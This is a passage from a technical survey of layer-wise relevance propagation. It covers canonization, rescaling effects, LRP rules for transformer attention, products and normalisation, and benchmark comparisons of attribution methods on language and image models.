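| αβ, α = 2 and β = 1 | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) |

Increasing x₂ raises v, so the folded maps have the right signs. With a separate layer, the sign-separating rules favour the input that raises u, even though raising u lowers v.

With a positive scale, the differences come from the constants. If c_j is not positive and the linear layer has no bias, the z+ rule gives the same map whether the layers are separate or folded. The αβ rule can still give different maps. For example, if the contributions to u are 4 and −1, the scale is 1 and c is −1, then v = 2. With a relevance of 2 on v, α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs receive 4 and −1 after folding, but 8 and −4 through separate layers, because the extra layer amplifies the relevance once more.

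Some implementations bypass normalisation by passing the relevance of v_j to u_j unchanged. Under LRP-0, this is equivalent to folding the layer and leaving c_j out of the denominator, so it distorts the map in the same way as leaving out any other bias.

### Canonization and its measured effect

Canonization means rewriting a network into a standard form, without changing its function, before applying LRP. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) credits the folding of batch normalisation for this purpose to Hui and Binder (2019) and to *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues, 2020).

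Networks such as VGG and ResNet normalise directly after a convolution, so the formula above applies. Other networks are harder to rewrite. If normalisation comes just before a convolution, folding moves c_j into the bias of that convolution. But the zeros that pad the image's border do not pass through the normalisation layer, so the new bias must vary with position. In an example from Pahde and colleagues, normalisation adds 1 to every value before a convolution with a 2 × 2 filter of ones. The new bias is 4 in the interior, 2 along the edges and 1 in the corners.

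DenseNets put a ReLU between the normalisation and the next convolution. Pahde and colleagues move the normalisation after the activation so that it can be folded into the convolution. To do this, they replace the ReLU with a unit that returns its input x where the normalised value would be positive and a threshold z elsewhere. This preserves the function but not the LRP-0 map. Suppose the normalisation computes x − 2, x is 1, and the next neuron also receives 1 from another input. In the original network, the ReLU outputs zero and x receives no relevance. In the rewritten network, the unit outputs its threshold of 2, and the folded normalisation gives the next neuron a bias of −2. Starting from the output of 1, LRP-0 gives x a relevance of 2, although small changes in x have no effect. The theorem about Gradient×Input doesn't cover the new unit because its flat part is not at zero.

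Guillemot and colleagues compared heatmaps from folding and bypassing by eye, using z+ in the hidden layers and z^B at the input. On a convolutional network for handwritten digits (99.2% accuracy), the heatmaps looked much the same, except that folding put less relevance inside the loops of digits such as 0 and 9. On a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, folding separated the object from the background more clearly, especially when the background was not uniform. Neither treatment solved the problem that batch normalisation caused in fully connected digit networks. Their heatmaps were unusable, with relevance on all the pixels in the centre, although their accuracy was above 97%.

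Pahde and colleagues measured the effect of canonization on four pretrained image classifiers, using 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and up to 640 images per class. The table shows their two composites. Both use LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, but one uses z+ in the convolutional layers and the other uses αβ (α = 2, β = 1). Faithfulness is the average drop in the output as blurring removes regions of the image, most relevant first. Localisation is the fraction of relevance inside the object's bounding box. Sensitivity is how much the map changes when the image changes slightly, so lower is better. Each cell gives the value before and after canonization.

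| Network | Convolutional rule | Faithfulness | Localisation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | z+ | 0.36, 0.39 | 0.64, 0.71 | 0.19, 0.21 |
| VGG-16 | αβ | 0.38, 0.39 | 0.65, 0.77 | 0.31, 0.34 |
| ResNet-18 | z+ | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.65, 0.69 | 0.14, 0.15 |
| ResNet-18 | αβ | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.69, 0.75 | 0.21, 0.26 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | z+ | 0.28, 0.30 | 0.69, 0.79 | 0.12, 0.21 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | αβ | 0.29, 0.20 | 0.79, 0.73 | 0.48, 0.49 |
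| DenseNet-121 | z+ | 0.26, 0.33 | 0.71, 0.77 | 0.63, 0.19 |
| DenseNet-121 | αβ | 0.25, 0.33 | 0.68, 0.81 | 0.65, 0.28 |

Localisation improved in seven of the eight cases, and DenseNet gained on every measure shown. On the other networks, the maps became slightly more sensitive and faithfulness changed little, except for a large fall with αβ on EfficientNet. Faithfulness also fell for that combination on a second dataset, Pascal VOC, from 0.18 to 0.11. Pahde and colleagues conclude that αβ is a poor choice for this network. Before canonization, however, αβ had scored higher than z+ on both faithfulness and localisation. The result of comparing two rules can therefore depend on whether the network was canonized first. Pahde and colleagues also found, in a grid search over γ on VGG-13, that canonization strongly affected which value in the lowest layers gave the most faithful maps.

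Arras and colleagues point out that bounding boxes are an imperfect reference because a classifier may also rely on an object's surroundings. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark avoids this problem by using artificial scenes with a plain background and marking the objects that each question concerns. Pahde and colleagues applied LRP and Excitation Backprop to a question-answering network and measured the fraction of the highest-ranked pixels that lay on those objects. For LRP, canonization raised this fraction from 0.54 to 0.63 for complex questions and left it at 0.70 for simple ones. For Excitation Backprop, canonization lowered it from 0.66 to 0.62 for complex questions and from 0.64 to 0.61 for simple ones.

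Canonization as practised does not make LRP implementation invariant. Pahde and colleagues define the canonical form as one shared by all networks that compute the same function, but folding normalisation layers doesn't produce such a form. The networks f and g above contain no normalisation layers, so folding leaves them unchanged.

### Rescaling a hidden unit

A ReLU satisfies ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c. Therefore, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c, and its outgoing weights by 1/c, scales the unit's activation by c but doesn't change the function the network computes.

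The unit's contributions to the layer above stay the same, because c and 1/c cancel. The contributions to the unit are all multiplied by c, which cancels in any rule that divides one sum of contributions by another. LRP-0, z+, αβ and γ therefore give the same messages as before. The argument also covers leaky ReLUs, but not tanh or GELU units, because rescaling them changes the function the network computes.

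LRP-ε with a fixed ε is different. Its factor at a unit with the sum z becomes

c|z| / (c|z| + ε) = |z| / (|z| + ε/c),

so multiplying the unit by c has the same effect as dividing its ε by c. In the example network at (2, 1), we use LRP-0 at the output y₁ and LRP-ε with ε = 1 at the hidden units, and rescale h₁.

| c | Factor at h₁ | Relevance of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.23, −1.56 |
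| 0.1 | 0.23 | 2.85, −1.96 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 7, −3 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 8.74, −3.44 |

At c = 0.01, x₂ has the larger relevance in absolute value, although the function is the same in every row. A very small ε avoids most of this effect. Setting each neuron's ε to a fixed fraction of the sum of its absolute contributions would remove it, because rescaling the neuron would then rescale ε by the same factor.

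Two other rules also depend on the scale of the units. Relative LRP doesn't divide by the sum, so rescaling a unit by c multiplies the relevance of every path through it by c. Gibaru and Nyiri's activity-based weights depend on how a unit's activation compares with the largest in its layer, which rescaling can change.

### The order of a product

A version of the problem also arises in multiplication, without signs or biases. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines a rule that splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. For the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24. Computing (x₁x₂)x₃ gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while computing x₁(x₂x₃) gives them 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both cases.

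The order matters because each multiplication halves the relevance again. Treating the product as one operation with three factors would give each input a relevance of 8, so a standard form could remove this dependence on order as well. You et al. confirmed this effect in small attention networks without a softmax, trained on handwritten digits. Two ways of grouping the matrix products computed the same function but gave different maps.

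### A defect or information about the computation

Sundararajan and colleagues regard sensitivity to the implementation as a flaw. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) agrees, warning that attributions with this sensitivity may encode unimportant aspects of a model's structure instead of its decision surface. If a user wants to know how a function depends on its inputs, two different maps for the same function can't both be correct.

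Pahde and colleagues accept that implementation invariance is desirable, but note that LRP explains a prediction as messages passing through a network, so the network's structure affects the result by design. Some questions concern that structure, such as which hidden units carried the evidence or which weights to keep when compressing a network. The function alone can't determine the answers, because two equivalent networks may have different hidden units. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) ranks hidden neurons and reports that DeepLIFT gave the best empirical results and ran faster than a version of Integrated Gradients for neurons, but notes that DeepLIFT may not always be preferable because it is not implementation invariant.

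This second view doesn't justify every difference between the maps. Folding a normalisation layer or rescaling a ReLU rearranges the same arithmetic, and it is hard to see what a user would learn from the resulting change in the map. The cancelling neurons are a problem for z+ on either view. The network computes two opposite contributions, but the z+ map shows only one of them, so it misrepresents both the computation and the function.

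But implementation invariance alone doesn't make a map useful. The plain gradient satisfies it, yet Sundararajan and colleagues reject the gradient, as Shrikumar and colleagues do, because it can be zero for a feature that changed the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem that path methods, which integrate the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, are the only attribution methods that always have four properties. They satisfy implementation invariance, give zero to variables that don't affect the function, combine attributions linearly when networks are combined linearly, and give attributions that sum to the change in output from the baseline. On ReLU networks, away from the isolated exceptions, LRP-0 has the first three properties, but it lacks the fourth when part of the relevance goes to biases.

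## Transformers: products, softmax and normalisation

LRP-0 matches Gradient×Input on networks that only add up weighted inputs and apply ReLUs or max-pooling. Transformers also multiply activations by one another and divide them by their own standard deviation. Gradient×Input counts relevance twice at a multiplication and loses nearly all of it at a normalisation. LRP needs extra rules for these operations, and the two main proposals split relevance differently.

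### Start and end conditions for a language model

A language model divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token by a vector, its embedding. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors. In each block, an attention layer moves information between tokens and a feed-forward layer processes each token separately, with a residual connection around each layer. A final linear layer turns the last token's vector into one logit for each possible next token.

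The backward pass usually starts from the logit of the predicted token. To explain why the model predicts "are" rather than "is", one starts from the difference between the two logits. In both cases, the pass leaves out the final softmax.

Relevance ends at the token embeddings. An embedding has hundreds or thousands of entries, and users want one number per token, so the last step adds up the relevances of the entries:

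R_t = Σ_d R_td.

If each R_td is an embedding entry times the corresponding derivative, their sum over d, R_t, is the dot product of the embedding and the vector of derivatives. Terms with opposite signs cancel within a token, but the total over all tokens stays the same.

### Products and gated units

For a product y = ab, the derivative with respect to a is b, so Gradient×Input assigns a · b = y to a. It also assigns y to b, so the total is 2y. With n factors, the total is ny.

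Two rules restore conservation. The first treats a as a constant, which makes it the weight of a linear neuron whose only input is b, so b receives all the relevance. This suits cases where a is a gate that controls how much of the signal b passes through. The second gives each factor half the relevance. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives this equal split from Shapley values with a baseline of zero. Both factors get the same credit because setting either one to zero removes the whole product. The drawback, which You and colleagues found, is that the split depends on how a network groups a longer product.

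The feed-forward layers of Llama models contain gates of the form y = SiLU(a) · b, where a and b are linear functions of the token's vector. SiLU(a) = a/(1 + exp(−a)) is a smooth approximation of the ReLU. At a = 1 and b = 2, SiLU(a) is 0.73 and y is 1.46.

| Rule | Relevance of a | Relevance of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 1.86 | 1.46 | 3.32 |
| Gate constant | 0 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
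| Equal split | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.46 |

The Gradient×Input total is more than 2y because the derivative of SiLU at a = 1 is 0.93, which is larger than SiLU(a)/a = 0.73. In the equal-split row, SiLU(a) passes all its relevance to a, its only input. This identity rule replaces f′(z) with f(z)/z, as in the theorem for general activation functions.

Because a and b come from the same token's vector, both LRP rules give that token the same total relevance if there are no biases. But they distribute it differently over the vector's entries, which can change the tokens' relevances in lower layers.

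### Attention

To update the token at one position, an attention head computes a query vector q from that token, and a key k_i and a value v_i from every token i that it may read. It then computes

- scores u_i = q · k_i / √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors
- weights p_i = exp(u_i) / Σ_k exp(u_k), which is a softmax of the scores
- the output y = Σ_i p_i v_i.

A token can therefore affect the output through both its value and the attention weights. In a minimal example, every vector has a single entry, and the embeddings x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 serve as both keys and values. The query is x′ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The scores are then 2.20 and 1.10, the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is y = 1.75.

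Gradient×Input assigns 1.75 to the tokens through the values. Through the attention weights, it assigns u_i p_i (x_i − y) to each score, which gives 0.412 and −0.206. These sum to 0.206, the attention-weighted covariance of scores and values. Each score is a product of x_i and x′, so Gradient×Input assigns this sum once to the x_i and once to x′, and the total is 1.75 + 2 × 0.206 = 2.162. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves this conservation equation for centred scores and embeddings. In this example, it holds without centring.

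Their remedy, which later papers call CP-LRP for "conservative propagation", is to treat the weights p_i as constants. The head then becomes a linear layer, and LRP-0 gives value i the share

K_i = p_i v_i / Σ_k p_k v_k,

separately for each entry of the output. The scores, keys and query receive nothing from the head, so a token can't get relevance for having directed attention to another token.

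AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, lets relevance reach the scores. It first splits an output entry's relevance over the terms p_i v_i as LRP-ε would, and then halves each term's relevance between weight and value. For an output entry y_d with relevance R_d, this gives

R(v_id) = p_i v_id R_d / (2y_d) and R(p_i) = Σ_d p_i v_id R_d / (2y_d),

apart from a small ε in the denominators. The softmax then passes on

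R(u_i) = u_i (R(p_i) − p_i Σ_k R(p_k)),

and each score divides its relevance equally between the query and the key. A score therefore receives relevance only if its token's part of the relevance differs from its attention weight.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x′ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 1.912 | 0.044 | 0.206 | 2.162 |
| Constant weights | 1.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 1.750 |
| AttnLRP | 0.853 | 0.074 | 0.051 | 0.978 |

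AttnLRP assigns relevance of 0.875 to the values and 0.875 to the attention weights. Only 0.103 of the weights' share passes back through the softmax, and the other 0.772 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues assign the lost part to a hidden bias, because a softmax over N scores returns 1/N even when every score is zero. They count relevance on a bias as conserved, but it never reaches a token. Residual connections don't lose relevance this way, so AttnLRP gives less weight than the constant-weight rule does to information that crossed many attention layers.

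Adding the same number to every score also changes the relevance that the softmax rule gives each score, even though the weights stay the same. The total relevance of the scores does not change, because the bracketed terms in the formula add up to zero.

The three methods agree most closely when a head reads equal values from all tokens. The attention weights then can't affect the output, so Gradient×Input and the constant-weight rule produce the same messages, and AttnLRP gives every value half as much relevance. When the values are unequal, the proportions differ, as in the table.

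### Normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Llama models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Both then apply a learned scale, and layer normalisation usually adds a learned shift.

Doubling all entries of the input to layer normalisation leaves the normalised vector unchanged. The derivative of the output in the direction of the input is therefore zero, and the Gradient×Input relevances add up to this derivative. In practice, a small constant δ inside the square root prevents division by zero, so a small fraction of the relevance remains. Ali and colleagues show that this fraction is δ/(Var + δ), which is about one millionth for a variance of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

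If RMSNorm receives (3, 4), the first normalised value is 3/3.54 = 0.85. For this value, Gradient×Input assigns 0.54 to the first entry and −0.54 to the second, which is negative because raising the second entry would increase the divisor. Treating the divisor as a constant gives 0.85 and 0 instead. These scores conserve relevance but no longer show that the second entry suppresses the first.

Both LRP methods use this rule. The subtraction of the mean is linear, so Ali and colleagues apply LRP-0 to it. With N entries, entry i receives the share

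K_ij = x_i(δ_ij − 1/N) / Σ_k x_k(δ_kj − 1/N)

of the relevance of normalised entry j, where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The constant divisor cancels.

Achtibat and colleagues justify treating the normalisation's divisor as constant with a Taylor expansion around the origin. For the softmax, they expand around the actual input and accept that a bias term absorbs relevance. They reject this expansion for the normalisation because the bias term would absorb nearly all the relevance.

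### Both methods as Gradient×Input

A user can implement either method by changing a few lines of the forward pass and then running Gradient×Input. Ali and colleagues do this for attention and layer normalisation. Arras and colleagues prove that this works for every operation in a transformer and extend the approach to AttnLRP. In the table, square brackets mark a quantity that automatic differentiation treats as a constant.

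| Operation | Rule | Method | Altered forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | LRP-0 | both | none |
| Activation function | all to its input | both | z · [f(z)/z] |
| Product ab | all to b | constant weights | [a] · b |
| Product ab | half to each | AttnLRP | ½ab + [½ab] |
| Softmax | formula above | AttnLRP | none |
| Normalisation | constant divisor | both | (x − mean) / [standard deviation] |

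The changes do not affect the value that any operation returns. The proofs assume that the relevance of an operation's output y is y · g, where g is the derivative of the explained logit with respect to y in the altered network. They then show that the relevance of each input is also its value times the derivative of the logit with respect to that input.

For the equal split, only the first ½ab has a derivative, which is ½b with respect to a. The relevance of a is therefore a · ½b · g = ½yg, half of the output's relevance, and the same holds for b. If the code treats a as a constant, the derivative with respect to a is zero, so a receives no relevance and b receives b · a · g = yg. If the code treats the standard deviation as a constant, normalisation is a linear layer, which LRP-0 covers.

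The softmax needs no change, because AttnLRP's rule for it is ordinary Gradient×Input. The derivative of p_k with respect to u_i is p_i(1 − p_i) if k = i and −p_k p_i otherwise. Writing g_k for the derivative of the logit with respect to p_k, the relevance of score i is

u_i Σ_k g_k · ∂p_k/∂u_i = u_i (p_i g_i − p_i Σ_k p_k g_k).

Each p_k g_k is the relevance of weight k, which gives the formula.

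Every operation passes the form "value times derivative" down to the next, so one backward pass gives the relevances at all layers. As before, the match requires ε to be zero and propagation to start from the logit's value. Arras and colleagues also write the z+ rule this way, computing the sum as P_j · [z_j/P_j], where P_j is the sum of the positive contributions.

LXT, the toolbox that Achtibat and colleagues released, now uses this technique. According to LXT's *Quickstart*, it is identical to the original AttnLRP but more efficient. Arras and colleagues measured their speedup against the older version of LXT.

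### Early tests of the rules

Ali and colleagues tested their two rules separately and together in 2022. They started from an empty text, added the tokens in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the area under the probability curve was 0.847 for Gradient×Input. It was 0.855 with the attention rule, which holds the attention weights constant, 0.907 with the normalisation rule, which holds the standard deviation constant, and 0.908 with both. The normalisation rule alone scored higher than the attention rule alone on all nine of their datasets, which included images and molecules represented as graphs. This fits the algebra, in which normalisation destroys almost all relevance and attention only distorts it.

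They also compared the sum of the relevances with the output. For their image model, the Gradient×Input sums were almost anticorrelated with the output. The sums under the new rules followed the output closely, except for small deviations that probably came from biases.

Achtibat and colleagues reported in 2024 that AttnLRP did better than constant weights on all the models they tested. They measured the area between two curves, one from removing the least relevant tokens first and one from removing the most relevant first. On Llama 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 2.50 against 1.72 for constant weights on film reviews, and 10.93 against 7.85 on predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles.

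The gap was widest on Mixtral 8x7b, whose layers use a further softmax to select among several feed-forward networks. The most relevant token lay inside the correct answer in 96% of cases with AttnLRP and 50% with constant weights. On Flan-T5-XL, which has standard attention layers, the figures were 94% and 91%.

On a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, the choice of rule for the linear layers affected the score more than the choice of rule for attention. With attention weights treated as constants, replacing LRP-ε with the γ rule in the linear layers raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06. Also switching the attention rule to AttnLRP raised it only to 6.19.

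### Subject-verb agreement

Removing tokens produces texts unlike those a model saw in training, so a low score may reflect the damaged text. Arras and colleagues (2025) instead used a task where grammar determines which word should matter. In "the keys to the cabinet", for example, the next verb must be "are" rather than "is", because its subject is "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet".

Their benchmark has about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia, each with one to four such distracting nouns between the subject and the verb. A parser identified the subject. The GPT-2 and Llama models received the text before the verb, and the BERT models, which fill in missing words, received the whole sentence with the verb hidden. The backward pass started from the logit of the predicted verb form minus the logit of the other form. Arras and colleagues scored only the sentences for which the model chose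 the right form, which were at least 92% of all the sentences for every model.

The table shows how often one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject. "LRP" here means treating attention weights as constants and using the identity rule for activation functions. ALTI-Logit, a related method, also treats attention weights as constants but doesn't trace the feed-forward layers' contributions back to tokens. "Gradient" scores a token by the size of its derivative.

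| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient | Gradient×Input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| BERT-large | – | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

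Unmodified Gradient×Input did little better than chance on GPT-2 XL and slightly worse on GPT-2 small, so the altered derivatives make a large practical difference. Of the two treatments of attention, AttnLRP did clearly better than LRP on Llama and BERT, but LRP did better on GPT-2. This contradicts the uniform advantage reported for AttnLRP in 2024. Arras and colleagues can't explain the reversal, since the models have similar components.

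The ranking on GPT-2 also depends on the measure. LRP placed the largest fraction of positive relevance on the subject, with 0.37 on the small model and 0.41 on the XL model. No method scored above 0.41 on any model, so most of the positive relevance always lay outside the subject. Some of it may be correct, because a model can use other words to find the subject. Arras and colleagues also tested whether the sign of the relevance separates the subject from all other tokens. Gradient×Input scored best, at close to chance level, and the LRP methods scored below chance, which they take as a sign that the measure is unsuitable.

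According to LXT's package page, GPT-2 works best with contrastive explanations, such as a difference of two logits. The benchmark already used a contrastive explanation, so the start condition doesn't explain AttnLRP's weaker results there. The page also warns that attribution for Qwen 3, a newer model family, is biased toward the first token.

### Relevance of positions

A transformer needs information about word order, and whether the explanation shows this information depends on where the backward pass ends. In BERT and GPT-2, the input to the first block is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. Ali and colleagues end the backward pass at this sum, so each token's relevance includes that of its position. LRP-0 can divide this relevance between the two embeddings. Suppose x₁ = 2 in the attention example is the sum of a token embedding of 1.5 and a position embedding of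 0.5. Under constant weights, its relevance of 1.5 splits into 1.125 for the token and 0.375 for the position.

Multiplying the derivative by the token embedding alone leaves out the 0.375, so the map no longer adds up to the output. In the extreme case where a unit responds only to being at the start of the text, all of its relevance belongs to position embeddings, and a map of token embeddings shows none of it.

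Llama models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position instead of adding a position vector. An attention score therefore depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content. If attention weights are treated as constants, the scores receive no relevance, and neither do the positions. AttnLRP does propagate relevance to the scores, but the rotation is a fixed linear map that passes this relevance on to the tokens. If a head attends to the previous word regardless of what it is, AttnLRP attributes an effect of the word's position to its content. The sum of the relevances doesn't reveal this, because the tokens' relevance includes the share due to position.

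*Revisiting LRP* addresses this problem, and its subtitle calls positional attribution "the missing ingredient" for explaining transformers (*Revisiting LRP* (2025)).

 Without it, a reader can't tell whether a prediction depended on which word appeared or on where it stood.

### Relevance of hidden components

A user can end the backward pass inside the network to find which parts of the model produced an output. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stops at the neurons of one encoder layer to rank its attention heads. AttnLRP can also stop at neurons in the feed-forward layers and at the keys and values inside attention.

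Achtibat and colleagues tried this on Phi-1.5, a small language model that completes "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons, in layer 17, also responds strongly to texts about cold weather. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model's completion placed ice bears in a candy store. Amplifying the second neuron might have changed the answer on its own, so the example is weak evidence that the first neuron was necessary.

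Researchers who look for circuits, small sets of components that together perform a task, usually test components by changing their activations and observing the output, which requires many forward passes. Arras and colleagues note that gradient-based relevances can already replace some of these tests, and suggest that LRP might do so more accurately because it does better than they do on input tokens. Their benchmark covers only input tokens, so it doesn't test this suggestion.

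*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) also applies the altered derivatives to time series. It trains a transformer to forecast several variables, then averages each input's absolute relevance over many samples to estimate which variables drive which. This average replaces the mean squared derivative. The two measures can rank variables differently because, for a linear function, the average relevance grows with the scale of the variable but the derivative doesn't.

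### Rules for single operations

Most LRP software attaches its rules to modules such as an attention layer, so a new architecture needs new code. DynamicLRP attaches them to the elementary operations that a library like PyTorch records in its computation graph for automatic differentiation, such as additions and matrix products. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) implements rules for 47 types of operation. These covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the graphs of 15 image, text and audio models, including the non-transformer Mamba.

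The graph stores only what differentiation needs, and this causes a difficulty. The derivative of c = a + b is 1 for both terms, so PyTorch doesn't keep a and b, but a propagation rule needs them to split the relevance. DynamicLRP then creates a placeholder, called a promise, and proceeds in three steps:

1. It continues down the graph until it finds an operation that did store its activation.
2. It recomputes the missing values from there.
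3. It splits the postponed relevance and applies the rules of the operations it passed on the way.

Residual connections can block this procedure, because one branch may need a value that lies beyond the point where the branches meet. The search then proceeds ahead of the normal order. The running time is still proportional to that of an ordinary backward pass.

The altered-derivative technique avoids the difficulty for LRP-0, since it passes derivatives down through an addition and needs activations only at the end. But for a sum a + b, DynamicLRP assigns the fraction |a| / (|a| + |b|) of the relevance to a, instead of using LRP-0. If a = 3, b = −1 and the sum has a relevance of 2, LRP-0 assigns 3 and −1, while DynamicLRP assigns 1.5 and 0.5. This is the absolute-value split that Bach and colleagues warned against. Every residual connection contains an addition, so DynamicLRP's maps can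 differ from AttnLRP's even if all other rules are the same.

Lee and Millan Arias measured the quality of the maps on four models. On answerable questions from SQuAD v2, the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer 93.7% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large. For the two image models, they measured the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant regions first and the other for removing the most relevant regions first.

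| Model | Method | Area between curves | Images per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.0 | 0.96 GB |
| ViT-B-16 | DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.7 | 1.6 GB |
| VGG16 | LRP in Zennit | 1.69 | 29.4 | 1.4 GB |
| VGG16 | DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.8 | 2.3 GB |

Lee and Millan Arias tuned their rules to imitate AttnLRP on the vision transformer, so the tie there is unsurprising. They also skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the last matrix product of each attention layer. The paper is inconsistent about which of two image datasets was used with which model. Covering an operation only means having a rule for it, so the 11 models without such measurements show that the software runs on many architectures, but not that its maps are accurate there.

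## What the choice of rule changes on trained image classifiers

The algebra doesn't show how much the differences between the rules matter in a network with millions of units. Gibaru and Nyiri, in a paper dated November 2026, measured these differences on VGG-16, a ReLU network with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. They started every backward pass from the logit of the predicted class and left each bias its share of the relevance, so the relevance of the pixels and biases adds up to that logit.

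### The comparison on VGG-16

The faithfulness test divides a photograph into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and adds up the relevance in each. It then blurs the patches one at a time, once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order. If the map correctly shows which regions matter, the output falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. The score is the area between the two curves, and a random map scores about zero. Gibaru and Nyiri ran this test on 200 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and used the same photographs to measure how much relevance ends on the biases.

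They measured localisation on 200 photographs of cats and dogs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, which marks the outline of each animal. The score is the fraction of the absolute relevance that lies on the animal. To measure class sensitivity, they computed maps for the two classes with the highest logits on each of 50 more Imagenette photographs, then calculated the rank correlation between the two maps' absolute relevance. A correlation of 1 means that both maps rank the pixels in the same order.

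| Rule | Share left to biases | Negative share of pixel relevance | Faithfulness | Localisation | Class correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 50% | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 |
| z+ | 16% | 0% | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| αβ, α = 2 and β = 1 | 32% | 20% | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| Activity-based weights | 10% | 0% | 0.419 | 0.785 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0% | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn, both signs | 40% | 2% | 0.427 | 0.820 | 1.00 |
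| Random map | – | – | −0.001 | 0.577 | – |

The αβ row uses the repaired version of the rule, which Gibaru and Nyiri write with weights 2 and −1. All the rules conserved the logit up to rounding error.

Under LRP-0, the pixels account for only 8% of the logit. Positive and negative relevance alternate from pixel to pixel and almost cancel. The bias share measures how much of the logit the pixel map leaves out. It doesn't show whether the map is correct, because a shift in how the images are encoded can by itself move relevance between pixels and biases.

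LRP-0 also scores barely above a random map on faithfulness, partly because relevances of opposite sign cancel when the test adds them up within a patch. Another likely reason is that blurring a patch is a large change, while LRP-0 returns the terms of the linear function active at the original photograph. Even when those terms are exact, they can poorly predict what happens when a whole region disappears. The low score is therefore evidence against using LRP-0 to find the regions the prediction needs, but not against using it to get the local linear terms.

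The z+ and αβ rules score equally on faithfulness on average, with a mean difference of 0.000 ± 0.003 on the same photographs. The αβ rule places more of its relevance on the animals, but the animals fill about 58% of the average photograph, so even a random map scores 0.577 on this measure. As with bounding boxes, a correct map also scores lower if the classifier uses the background.

### Sinkhorn relevance propagation

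The method behind the two Sinkhorn rows, which also comes from Gibaru and Nyiri, searches for the conserving flow that is closest, over all connections at once, to the contributions of the forward pass, instead of splitting relevance from the top down. By default it uses only the positive contributions.

Suppose one input contributes 1 to each of two hidden units, which contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. The z+ rule gives the hidden units 4 and 1, because it looks only at the last layer when it splits the output. The Sinkhorn flow gives them 10/3 and 5/3. For two such paths, the ratio of the flows is the square root of the ratio of the products of the contributions:

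√((1 × 4) / (1 × 1)) = 2.

On VGG-16, the resulting maps followed edges and textures in the lower layers and were less faithful than those of z+. A variant that includes negative contributions was no more faithful than z+, scoring within 0.004 of it, and took 93 seconds per image compared with 0.16 seconds for z+.

### A small amount of noise

LRP-0 relevance jumps when a ReLU switches on, while z+ relevance is continuous there. To see how much this matters in practice, Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to 40 photographs. The logit changed by a median of only 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the noise switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLU units and changed which input was largest in 2785 max-pooling windows.

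| Rule | Median change of the map |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1.5% |
| z+ | 0.06% |
| αβ, α = 2 and β = 1 | 0.073% |
| Activity-based weights | 0.11% |

Measured by the sum of absolute differences, the LRP-0 map changed 25 times as much as the z+ map, which fits the theory. But the test can't isolate the effect of the ReLU jumps, because many units switched at once and a change in which input max-pooling selects can move relevance under every rule. Stability also doesn't show that a map is correct, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable.

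### ConvNeXt-Tiny

ConvNeXt-Tiny classifies 82.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 71.6% for VGG-16. ConvNeXt-Tiny's hidden values can be positive or negative, so several results for ReLU networks don't apply to it.

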